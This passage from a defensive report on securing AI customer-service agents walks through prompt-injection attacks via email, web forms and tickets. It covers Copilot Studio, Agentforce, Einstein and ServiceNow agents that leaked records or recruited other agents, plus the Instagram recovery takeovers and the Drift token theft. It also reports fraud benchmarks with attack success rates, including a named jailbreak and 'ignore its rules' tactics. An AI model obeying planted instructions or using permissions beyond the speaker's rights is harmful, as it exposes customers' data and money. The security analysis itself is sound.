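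Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes a simplified copy of this agent that the company built to attack. The copy started work whenever its inbox received an email from anyone. It could read a file that matched customer accounts with support staff, fetch records from a Salesforce customer database and send email. It therefore had all three abilities.

The attack took four emails, each with instructions for the agent:

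1. The first asked for the names of the agent's information sources. The agent replied to the attacker with the name of the staff file.
2. The second asked for its tools. The reply listed the ones Zenity had connected, and also a search tool that Copilot Studio uses internally.
3. The third named the staff file and asked for its contents, and the agent sent the whole file.
4. The fourth told the agent how to use its Salesforce tool and where to send the results. The agent replied with dozens of customer records, as many as fitted in one email.

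After the first two emails, the attacker could refer to the file and the tool by name, which made the other two emails possible. The staff file in the copy had about ten rows, but Zenity says the agent could leak around 100 rows at a time. Nobody at the target company had to open a message or click a link.

Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft, which rated the flaw critical, confirmed it in March, issued a fix on April 24 and paid an $8,000 bounty four days later. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity inferred from its tests that it was mainly a classifier that detects prompt injections. The original emails no longer worked, but Zenity warned that other wordings would work. Its co-founder Michael Bargury argued at Black Hat that companies should rely on "hard boundaries", meaning limits that no wording can bypass.

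This agent only needed to email the company's own staff, because its job was to forward requests to them. If the orchestrator had checked each recipient against a list of employees, the attacker would have received nothing, even if the agent had obeyed all four emails. Zenity advises companies to specify which addresses can trigger an agent. That is sensible for an internal inbox, but a support inbox has to accept mail from new customers.

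Bargury and Sharbat's team also searched the internet for other Copilot Studio agents and found more than 3,500. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports only that the team found these agents, not that they were vulnerable, and many may have had no private data or no way to send it. In the trade press, Mitchell (2025) overstated the finding in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, writing that over 3,500 agents "remain wide open" to similar attacks. The demonstration used a copy of McKinsey's agent with test data, so it exposed no real customers and doesn't show whether McKinsey's own agent would have failed.

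### Attacks through web forms

An attacker can also reach an agent through a company's website forms. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature saves a visitor's answers in the company's customer database as a "lead", or possible sale. In July 2025 the security company Noma reported an attack, which it named ForcedLeak, on Agentforce through such forms. Noma rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News (2025).

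The attacker wrote instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked Agentforce about the lead, the model answered the question and collected the email addresses of other leads. It put these addresses into the URL of an image in its reply, so the employee's browser sent them to the attacker's server.

To prevent this, Salesforce let its pages load images only from a list of trusted domains. But Willison (2025) explains in *ForcedLeak* that the list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers bought it for $5, and the browser then trusted their server. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that, for the same reason, a real attack would have had a good chance of going unnoticed.

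Salesforce recovered the domain and, in September 2025, began to block Agentforce from producing links to addresses outside a trusted list. This fix blocks one way of sending data out, even after a prompt injection succeeds. It depends on keeping the list up to date, and an outdated list had made ForcedLeak possible.

It also left email open. In April 2026, the security company Capsule described PipeLeak, an attack that started with the same kind of form. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the hijacked agent retrieved many leads at once and emailed them to the attacker. Salesforce replied that the problem depended on how a customer had configured the agent, and that customers could require a person to approve such actions. Capsule objected that constant approvals defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. A list of permitted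 recipients would avoid much of this dispute, since routine messages would not need approval.

Capsule found a similar flaw, ShareLeak, in Copilot Studio a year after Microsoft fixed the one Zenity reported. The attacker's instructions came from the comment field of a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. The agent emailed customers' names, addresses and phone numbers to the attacker even though Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the activity as suspicious. Microsoft has since patched ShareLeak. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the official entry for the flaw, classifies it as command injection, the failure to neutralize special characters in a command. The label fits poorly because a hostile instruction in ordinary English contains no special characters.

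In 2025, Zenity's researchers used a public form to submit a support case to a company that used Einstein, another Salesforce assistant. When an employee asked about open cases, Einstein changed the email address in every contact record to one that the attacker controlled. The company's later emails would then pass through the attacker's server, so permission to edit contact details gave the attacker a way to read customers' mail, even though the change itself sent no data out.

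In August 2025, about a week after Zenity presented this attack, Salesforce began requiring a person to confirm before its agents updated contact details. Later that month it extended this requirement to password resets, order cancellations and several other actions. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* describe the changes as proactive and don't mention Zenity. Confirmation should work well against this attack, because an employee who has only asked for a summary will be surprised by a request to edit contacts. It will work less well for staff who approve dozens of such edits a day.

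### Agents that recruit other agents

Limits on one agent's tools are less useful if it can pass tasks to another agent. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, demonstrated this on Now Assist, a set of agents from ServiceNow. Many companies use ServiceNow's software to manage support tickets.

Now Assist agents can find one another and share work. When one can't finish a task, ServiceNow's software searches that agent's team for another that can. By default, agents in the same chat channel belong to the same team and are visible to each other. Costello found that many administrators didn't know this.

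He set up a user who could create tickets but not read anyone else's. In the description of a new ticket, this user told any agent reading it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the new one, and to find another agent if it couldn't. An administrator then asked a harmless agent, which sorts and summarizes tickets, to handle the new ticket. That agent couldn't edit records, so it passed the task to one that could. The second agent ran with the administrator's permissions, so it was able to copy the confidential text into the new ticket, where the low-level user read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

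The sorting agent would have looked safe in a check for the three abilities because it had no way to send data to the attacker, but the team of agents as a whole did. The team needed no email or web link to do this, since writing data to a record that the attacker can open has the same effect. In other tests, Costello got agents to email records out of the company and to give a user administrator rights.

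ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. He recommends requiring a person to approve each action by tools that edit records or send email. Administrators should also keep the setting that can override these approvals off, which is its default. AppOmni sells software that monitors such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but these settings don't require its product.

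Costello also recommends putting agents with different jobs in separate teams. The sorting agent might still follow the instruction in the ticket, but no other agent on its team would be able to copy the confidential text.

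## Whose account and whose permissions the system uses

The confidential ticket in Costello's ServiceNow test leaked because an agent followed a low-level user's instruction with an administrator's permissions. Customer-service systems can easily make this mistake because they often merge three questions:

- Who is speaking?
- Whose account does the request concern?
- Whose credential executes the tool call?

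When a logged-in customer asks the kitchen shop to refund their own kettle, the speaker and the account holder are the same person, but the system issues the refund with the credential of the shop's service account. Before using that credential, the system has to establish who is speaking and what that person may do.

The shop can't require every user to be the account holder. A woman may write about an order her father placed, and employees handling tickets routinely ask about other people's accounts. The shop needs rules for such cases. For example, it might let a gift recipient exchange the gift but not see the buyer's address.

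The language model can't verify a customer's identity by itself, because a claim to own account 7731 is only text in the context. A login session is better evidence because the shop's software creates it after checking a password.

### The confused deputy

The problem is much older than chatbots. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output from a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

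Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority "stemming from two sources". The user lent it the right to write to the user's own files, and Tymshare gave it the right to write to the compiler's home directory. The compiler could not specify which right to use when opening a file, so the operating system allowed access if either right permitted it.

The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but it became dangerous when Tymshare later gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking file names would not have fixed the problem well, because users had legitimate reasons to write to other directories and the list of sensitive files kept growing. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two.

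In the kitchen shop, `change_email` can turn the orchestrator into a confused deputy. The service account can change every customer's account, but a customer is entitled to change only their own. The `account_id` argument corresponds to the file name in the Tymshare case. If an impostor supplies another customer's ID and the model copies it into the call, the API accepts the request because the service account's credential is valid. As at Tymshare, the flaw can appear without a change to the tool's code. For example, the shop might have built `change_email` for a staff screen, where an employee had already checked the caller's identity, and later connected it to the chatbot.

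Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The compiler would have held a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have had to supply one for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it.

The shop could do something similar by creating a reference when a customer logs in that works only for that customer's account. The orchestrator would attach the reference to each call, and the model would fill in only the new email address. An attacker logged in as themselves could then change only their own address. Malicious instructions in a delivery note could still change the address of an honest customer who asked about the order, because the call would use that customer's reference. The shop would therefore still need the code sent to the old address.

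Confused deputies still turn up in deployed AI systems. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Rodney Beede's poster for DEF CON 34, reports on a month of attacks against two assistants that employees used through Slack. The assistants acted with the permissions of powerful service accounts rather than those of the employee who made the request. In threads with several people, an assistant leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. The speaker in such a thread can change with every message, so a system that identifies the user only once per conversation will misidentify anyone else who writes. A support email thread between a customer, a courier and an employee has the same problem. Beede's abstract gives no success rates, and both assistants served staff rather than customers.

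### The Instagram takeovers

A login session can't protect people who are locked out of their accounts. They need help because they can't prove who they are in the usual way, and an impostor will tell the same story.

In March 2026, Meta announced it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the assistant would be able to reset passwords and perform other important account tasks. By mid-April, attackers were using it to take over Instagram accounts.

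Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which pro-Iranian hackers demonstrated the method. The attacker apparently used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to connect from near the target's hometown. They requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the target's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code allowed the attacker to set a new password. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch confirmed the mailbox shown in the video had received the code.

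The code proved only that the attacker could read mail at an address they had just supplied, not that they owned the Instagram account. The system accepted the attacker's claim of ownership without checking it, then used its own permissions to reset the password.

The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The hackers also took short usernames, which people buy and sell, and claimed these were worth more than half a million dollars.

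Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to April 17, 2026, and its discovery to May 31. Instructions for the attack began to spread on Telegram, a messaging service, that same day, which suggests that Meta's own monitoring had missed more than six weeks of fraudulent resets.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated June 5, counts 37 Nebraska users who had not turned on two-factor authentication (2FA), whose passwords someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. 2FA requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the user's phone, as well as the password. Meta calls the number an upper bound because some of these users may have reset their own passwords. SecurityWeek reports that the same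 criteria and caveat apply to the total of 20,225.

ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) gives the total as a U.S. figure, but Maine's form has a field for the total number of people affected, not just those in the United States.

### Did the attackers trick the chatbot?

Meta says in its letter that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". The company blames a bug in a "separate code path", which failed to check that the email address in the request matched the one on the account. The system should have rejected an unknown address, but instead sent a password-reset link to it.

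Press reports mostly blamed the chatbot. Hackers "repeatedly tricked" it, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, which also quotes Meta's explanation. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as vulnerable to persuasion as human support staff.

The message in the hackers' video gave the account name and the new address, asked the assistant to link them and promised to send back the code. It used hardly any persuasion, contained no forged system notice and did not try to override Meta's instructions. Willison (2026) thought the case barely qualified as prompt injection and blamed Meta for connecting its support bot to a process that allowed an account takeover in one step.

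This evidence fits Meta's explanation reasonably well, though "worked as intended" is too favorable a description of a recovery tool that gave accounts to strangers. Meta has not published enough detail to show which decisions the language model made and which ordinary code made.

If the fault was a missing check in the code that sends reset links, Meta can add the check without changing the model. Training the model to resist manipulation would achieve little, because an honest user who is locked out would write almost the same message as a thief. But if the model was supposed to decide whether the user owned the account, the problem is larger, because Meta would have to move that decision into code and look for other actions that depend on the model's judgment in the same way.

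Meta chose the narrower repair and a review of similar recovery processes on its other platforms. On the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the tool and canceled the outstanding reset links. It then required affected account holders to verify their identity and choose new passwords. Before relaunching the tool, it plans to add a check that compares the email address in each request with the information already on the account.

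This comparison may not be enough. Meta's letter describes a reset link sent to an unknown address, but in the video the attacker first asked the assistant to add the new address to the account. If attackers can still do this, their address will already be on the account when the system makes the comparison, and the request will pass. Meta therefore also has to protect the step where an address is added.

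A strict comparison also excludes people who have lost access to their old mailbox, a common reason for needing account recovery. They need another way to prove their identity, such as a device that is still logged in. The company could also send a warning to the old address and wait a few days before making the change, to give the real owner time to object.

### Were accounts with two-factor authentication safe?

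Early reports differ on whether the flaw let attackers bypass 2FA. Quartz (2026) and Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* both said it did. Android Authority relied mainly on a statement by Jane Manchun Wong, a well-known software researcher, that someone had hijacked one of her secondary accounts even though it had 2FA.

The better evidence indicates that 2FA stopped this attack. According to Meta's letter, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the account holder had not enabled 2FA. The hackers who released the video also said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which includes 2FA. Their agreement makes the claim somewhat more credible, because Meta had a reason to play down the damage and the hackers had a reason to exaggerate it.

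The total of 20,225 doesn't show whether attackers could bypass 2FA, because Meta left accounts with 2FA out of the count. The letter also implies that attackers could still reset the passwords of such accounts but couldn't log in afterwards. This would explain Wong's second report, that someone had changed her main account's password without her knowledge, but not the loss of her secondary account. An attacker may have used another method on that account, or Meta's description may be incomplete, but one unexplained case is weak evidence that attackers could generally bypass 2FA.

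Accounts also differ on when the attacks ended. Meta said in its letter that it removed the vulnerable code path from its live systems on May 31. But Android Authority reported further takeovers after Meta announced a fix, and users of a Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button and left the underlying API open. If they were right, the first fix would have stopped only attackers who used the normal app. Some of the later password notices may have come from Meta's cleanup, since its spokesman Andy Stone had warned that users might receive them.

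Meta reported the breach to several state attorneys general, as the law requires. In June 2026, ClassActionU, a website that recruits clients for lawsuits, advertised an investigation into the breach. No lawsuit or penalty appears to have followed by early December.

### What each channel proves about the speaker

Instagram's assistant accepted a real proof of the wrong fact. Other support channels make similar mistakes, because each kind of evidence proves less than the system assumes:

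| Evidence | What it shows | How an attacker can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Login session | Someone logged in to this account | Steal the session cookie or reset the password |
| Sender's address in an email | Nothing, unless the mail system verifies it | Type the victim's address |
| Verified email | The message came from a server that may send mail for that domain | Add a second sender's address or trigger an automatic reply |
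| Caller's phone number | Very little | Fake the number |
| Answer to a security question | The caller knows or has guessed a fact | Try every possible answer |
| Code sent to the address on file | The speaker can read that mailbox or has guessed the code | Keep guessing |

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire got a chatbot to send a phishing message. The chatbot identified customers by the "From" line of an email, where a sender can type any address. If such a chatbot can also read bills or transfer money, an attacker can request these actions in the victim's name. The reply normally goes to the victim, but in some cases an attacker who put their own address in the CC line received a copy. Looking up accounts by email address alone is risky for the same reason, and was part of a chain of flaws in ServiceNow's software.

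Mail systems can detect much of this forgery. Every email has an "envelope" address, which servers use for delivery, and a From address, which people see. SPF checks whether the sending server is allowed to send mail for the domain in the envelope address. But passing this check helps only if the support agent uses the envelope address.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an attack that uses emails with two From addresses. The attacker put their own address first and the victim's last, then put their own address in the separate "Sender" field too. The mail system checked the attacker's domain and approved the message. The agent then looked up the account for the last From address, which was the victim's, and sent the victim's data to the address in the Sender field. The kitchen shop could prevent this by rejecting emails with more than one From address and using the single verified address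 for both the lookup and the reply.

Even a genuine email from a customer's mailbox may contain someone else's request. In another attack that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe, the attacker sends the customer an email that appears to come from the company's support address, with an instruction in the subject line. If the customer has an out-of-office reply turned on, their mail server sends it to the support address with the subject line included. The company then receives a genuine email from the customer's mailbox containing the attacker's instruction. The attack works only if the customer's mail server accepts the forged support email. The company can defend against it by having its agent ignore automatic replies, which mail servers usually mark as such.

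Many companies ask for a one-time code before an important change. The code protects the account only if the system limits guesses, and one agent restarted its count when an attacker added a comment to the email address. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire point out that an automated phone system may not count guesses already made in the chat, and that a caller who runs out of attempts may be able to get more by hanging up and calling again.

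Generating a new code for each attempt protects against a few extra guesses, but not unlimited guessing. Suppose a phone line uses four-digit codes and allows three guesses per call. An attacker who tries a different number each time will find a fixed code within 3,334 calls, and still has a 63% chance of guessing correctly at least once in that many calls if each call uses a new code. Longer codes make this much harder, but the shop also needs to count failed guesses for each account across chat, email and phone. It should slow down further attempts rather than lock the account permanently, because otherwise anyone could lock a customer out by deliberately guessing wrong.

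Some phone systems use even weaker checks. The simplest recognizes the number the customer is calling from, which an attacker can fake. Others ask for a booking reference, a postal code or the last four digits of the caller's Social Security number. In one case, the researchers took over an account by repeatedly guessing those four digits. There are only 10,000 possibilities, and unlike a code, the correct digits stay the same from one call to the next.

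A company's security therefore depends on the weakest channel that can make a given change. If the kitchen shop's chatbot sends a code to the old address before changing it, but the phone line asks only for a postal code, an impostor can avoid the chatbot's check by calling.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

A company can identify every speaker correctly and still lose its data if someone steals the credential its system uses to make tool calls. In August 2025, this happened to companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft. Drift uses OAuth tokens to connect to its clients' other systems, including their Salesforce customer databases. An OAuth token lets one program use another without a password, and often works for anyone who holds it.

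According to The Record, the security firm Mandiant traced the breach to an intruder who had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June 2025. The intruder later entered Drift's environment in Amazon's cloud and stole the tokens for its clients' connected systems.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat-intelligence group, describes how the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce databases between August 8 and at least August 18. They first counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and then retrieved the records. One query requested up to 10,000 support cases. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

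Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20. Salesloft at first believed that only clients with a Salesforce connection were at risk. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised Drift's clients to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised.

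The published accounts mention no prompt injection. The tokens let the attackers use the authority of Drift's chat agent directly, so they didn't have to get the agent to misuse it, as the user at Tymshare did with the compiler. A better input filter or a more robust language model would have made no difference. The damage depended on what the tokens allowed and how long they remained valid.

The damage from the Salesloft Drift breach also depended on what people had written in their support requests. The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and for access keys to Amazon's cloud and Snowflake, a data-storage service, so Larsen and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted more credentials. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that lost case data in the breach, doesn't ask customers for passwords or keys, but customers sometimes paste them into a case when they need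 help with a technical fault. The company searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, according to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025). It saw no suspicious activity involving the tokens but replaced them all.

If the kitchen shop uses a chat supplier that stores tokens for hundreds of companies, the shop can't prevent the theft of its token just by securing its own systems. It can reduce the damage by giving the supplier a token that can read orders but can't issue refunds or change email addresses. A thief could still read every order, unless using the token also required proof that a particular customer was present.

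The shop should also check that it can cancel the token. Beede found that one of the assistants in Slack still had access to GitHub after the user had disconnected it. Salesloft replaced its clients' tokens and its own employees' passwords, shortened login sessions on internal systems and reduced privileges to the minimum necessary. But new tokens can't protect secrets that the attackers have already copied from old support cases. Each affected company had to find and replace those secrets itself, which it could do only if it knew what its customers had pasted into their messages.

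## Refund and credit fraud by customers

A customer can defraud a company without taking over an account or stealing data, by getting a refund that the company's policy doesn't allow. The customer is who they claim to be, the intent classifier correctly labels the message "refund", and the payment system accepts the call the model proposes.

### A valid call and a permitted one

Suppose the kitchen shop refunds damaged goods for up to 30 days after delivery and never refunds more than the customer paid. On June 18, three logged-in customers each report that a $38 kettle arrived cracked. For each report, the model proposes an `issue_refund` call with that customer's order number and an amount of $38.

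| Order | Delivered | Already refunded | Does the policy allow $38? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48213 | June 16 | $0 | Yes |
| 46790 | May 12 | $0 | No, 37 days have passed |
| 47955 | June 9 | $20 | No, only $18 remains |

The three calls differ only in the order number. Each has the right format and a valid credential, and is for a refund of no more than the kettle's price on the customer's own order. The shop can tell the proper refund from the other two only by checking its database for the delivery date and the earlier refund.

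If the shop's code compares these values before it pays, the customer's claims can't change the result. But a customer can try to influence a language model that does the comparison, for example by saying that the parcel came last week or that an employee has already approved an exception, and the model may accept the claim without checking the record.

However, the database can't show whether the kettle in order 48213 was really cracked on arrival or whether the customer dropped it. Date checks and refund limits won't expose a false claim like this, but the shop can ask for a photo or for the kettle back.

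### Why success with cooperative customers says little about fraud

The widely used benchmark tau-bench, released in 2024, measures how well agents serve customers while following company policy. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes its 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, in which a language model plays the customer. The agent passes a task if the database ends in exactly the expected state and its replies contain the information the customer needed.

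Scores on the retail tasks are now high. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), which collects published results, ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first in August 2026 with 91.9%. Such scores are somewhat unreliable even as a measure of good service. *J-tau* (2026) reports that tau-bench still contains tasks no agent can solve, and that its method of combining scores inflates some models' results. In December 2025, Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's examples included questions from the test.

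Tests with simulated customers can miss an agent's vulnerability to fraud because the simulated customers don't try to deceive it. An agent that believes everything it hears can do well if everyone tells the truth. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls simulated customers' tendency to be too cooperative "benevolence bias". Simulated customers also differ from honest people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared human and simulated customers on 165 tau-bench tasks and found that they behaved differently.

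*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) adapted tau-bench to test agents against dishonest customers. In 20 of the 50 airline tasks, the customer wanted something the policy forbids, such as canceling a ticket that can't be canceled. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the forbidden action, so an agent that failed a task by calling the wrong tool didn't count as deceived.

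The attack system, CRAFT, divides the deception among four language-model components. One finds the policy rules that would block the customer's request. Another invents a false premise, such as that the customer bought insurance, and a third lists true facts to leave out, such as that the ticket is basic economy. The last talks to the agent and adapts to its replies. The table shows how often each approach worked when GPT-4o played both the customer and the airline's agent.

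| Simulated customer | Success in one attempt | At least one success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70% | 85% |
| Emotional pressure | 50% | 65% |
| Ordinary tau-bench customer | 42.5% | 60% |
| "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak | 35% | 50% |

The jailbreak worked less well than a plain request, perhaps because it made the customer's intentions obvious. Nakash and colleagues found that an attack usually failed once the agent recognized malicious intent or refused firmly. CRAFT's success rate fell to 55% without the component that analyzed the policy, so knowledge of the policy also mattered. Many refund policies are public, but an outsider may not know internal limits, such as how much credit an agent can grant.

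In the retail tasks, the researchers added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions. GPT-4o broke this rule in only 2.5% of CRAFT's attempts, but Qwen2.5 70B broke it in 31.7%. An agent can more easily check whether a customer has been authenticated than whether a traveler's story is true. Reminding the agents of the relevant airline rules before each reply made attacks less successful, but CRAFT still succeeded more than 80% of the time when given four attempts. The study's five models all date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them.

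### Tactics and sectors

In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) tested five models on 100 scripted messages from profit-seeking customers, ten for each of ten kinds of service, including airlines, hotels, banks and shops. Each model wrote one reply to every message. In separate calls, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored each reply from 0 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the customer.

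| Tactic | What the customer does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting | Breaks the request into pieces and asks the model to join them | 26% |
| Adversarial suffix | Adds nonsense text, pressure or a link | 19% |
| Role play | Claims to be a manager or gives the model a new role | 12% |
| Obfuscation | Encodes or disguises the request | 12% |
| Instruction manipulation | Tells the model to ignore its rules | 10% |

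These rates are adjusted for differences between services, models and judges. The two judges largely agreed on the order of the tactics.

Attacks succeeded most often against airline support, at about 56%, followed by the hotel front desk at 28%. The rates were roughly 13% to 17% for the bank, the car dealer and the electronics shop, and 2% to 6% for housing, healthcare and second-hand sales. Among the models, DeepSeek v3.2 had the highest attack success rate at 26.5%, followed by GPT-5 at 22.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 14%, the older GPT-4o at 8.5% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 6.5%. Newer versions have since replaced all five models.

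The comparison between sectors is weak because the customers asked for different things. In nearly all the healthcare messages, they asked for medical records, whereas in the paper's airline examples they asked for refunds and fare waivers. Models may refuse requests for medical records more readily than requests to waive a fee. With only ten messages per service, a few easy requests could also raise a sector's rate considerably.

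The scores don't measure how much money a company would lose, either. The benchmark has no retrieval and no real tools, so no model could look up an order or pay a refund. A reply could score 4 if it agreed to a request but stated that the model lacked the access to carry it out. The instructions told each model to follow company policy but mostly didn't state the policy, and the judges rated whether the model had agreed to the request, not whether a rule forbade it. Zhang presents the results as a test of the first reply, which describes them more accurately than a ranking of real fraud risk would. A company could use them to choose which tactics to try on its own system.

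### Agents that can pay refunds

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents on a simulated customer-service platform with working tools for looking up customers, refunding orders, granting store credit, processing returns, editing cases and sending email. The platform's policy requires the agent to pass a case to a human manager if the refund exceeds $750 for an item or $1,500 for an order. Store credit may not exceed $100 per incident or $150 per day. After each attack, software checks the platform's records to see whether the attacker reached the goal.

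The tests include direct attacks, some supported by planted text, and indirect attacks that arrive through records or tool descriptions. An automated attacker tested each attack on GPT-5.1 and revised it up to ten times. The researchers kept successful attacks for the benchmark and then used them on other models.

The table gives the success rates for financial fraud, which includes refunds after the deadline, inflated amounts and credits above the limit. The frameworks are the software that runs each model and its tools.

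| Model and framework | Direct, goal stated plainly | Direct, optimized attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 25.0% | 95.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 10.0% | 95.0% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 10.0% | 75.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 0% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0% | 0% | 17.6% |

Fraud was the only one of six types of harm that any model carried out when the attacker stated the goal plainly. Every model refused plain requests to reveal another customer's data or cancel other people's orders in bulk. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity, because the same refund or credit tool call can settle an honest complaint or break the policy, and the agent can tell which only by checking the limits.

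Because the researchers developed the attacks against GPT-5.1, the results probably exaggerate the gap between OpenAI's models and the others. Someone who spent as long refining attacks against Claude might achieve a success rate above 0%. The direct results are all multiples of 5%, which suggests there were about 20 fraud tasks, so a single task could change a rate by five percentage points. All the models in the table have successors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

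The study also gives strong evidence that good service and resistance to fraud are different abilities. GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's framework and Claude Opus 4.6 on Claude Code completed almost the same share of honest customers' tasks, 91.3% and 91.4%. But across all six types of harm, optimized direct attacks succeeded 70.2% of the time against the GPT-5.2 system and 1.3% of the time against the Claude system.

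### Customers who build trust or change their story

Newer models still make mistakes when a customer keeps negotiating. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a retail agent with 33 tools against simulated customers who couldn't see its policy. Each customer had a plausible story and a list of tactics to try after a refusal, such as claiming urgency, saying another agent had approved the request, or demanding a manager. In one scenario, the customer wanted a refund sent to an outside email address as a new gift card, without the required approval.

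When the simulated customer had prepared tactics, the agent failed in 28.19% of conversations with Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When the same customer had the goal and the facts but no prepared tactics, the rates were 11.76% and 22.22%. The failures include both successful frauds and conversations in which the agent resisted the forbidden request but then didn't complete a legitimate one. The benchmark counts the second kind because a shop that refuses every request doesn't serve its customers.

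In another version of the test, the agents were more vulnerable when the customer first completed an unrelated, permitted task, such as naming someone to pick up an order, and then began the attack. The failure rate rose to 42.15% for Opus 4.8 and 50.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute this to trust built up earlier in the conversation. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the increase, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Mistral Large 3 failed less often in attacks of similar length without the permitted task. Sending the policy again just before the attack made almost no difference to the two models tested.

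A customer's earlier statements can also make an otherwise acceptable request improper. Suppose a customer tells the kitchen shop's agent that they dropped the kettle, hears that the policy doesn't cover accidents, and then says that it arrived cracked. The delivery date and the amount are still acceptable, so a check of the order record alone would allow the refund. The agent has to take the admission into account. If the customer starts a new chat, the agent can do this only if the shop saved the earlier chat and gives the agent access to it.

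*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests models against attacks on a simulated bank. In some tests, the caller fails a check or reveals a disqualifying fact, then makes an otherwise acceptable request. The paper's first lesson is that "authentication is not authorization", meaning that a verified customer can still ask for something the bank must refuse. Four models handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of the 107 attacks safely.

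Nine of the tasks concern first-party fraud, in which customers make claims that their own account records contradict. Gemini 3.6 Flash stopped seven of these attacks, Nemotron 3 Ultra four, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite three and gpt-oss-120b two. Small differences between models mean little, because each model tried each task once and a language model judged the transcripts without a separate check of the bank's records.

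These results also depend on the agent receiving the right policy documents when it searches. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the rules itself among 698 documents, its overall score fell from 64.5% to 51%. An agent that would obey the refund deadline may still pay a late refund because it never found the page stating the deadline.

### Are human agents harder to deceive?

The support staff an AI agent would replace also believe false stories, make exceptions for persistent callers and overlook dates. Pai and Xian cite US government reports of roughly $16–18 billion in fraud losses in 2025 and note that AI agents did not cause these losses. That total covers many kinds of fraud, so it doesn't show how often support staff approve improper refunds.

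None of these benchmarks tests trained human staff on the same dishonest requests, so they provide no good evidence that AI agents are better or worse than people. A fair comparison would give both groups the same policy, records and customers, and would count wrongful refusals of honest customers as well as improper payments.

An AI agent might make fewer errors per request than staff and still lose the business more money. Suppose the kitchen shop's staff receive 50 improper $38 refund requests a month and pay one in ten, so the shop loses $190. If an AI agent paid only one in twenty, but its speed and constant availability attracted 500 such requests, the shop would lose $950. An attacker can also reuse wording that works on one copy of the agent, whereas employees may respond differently or warn each other. But an AI agent doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, and the shop can correct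 every copy at once.

### Combining a request with planted text

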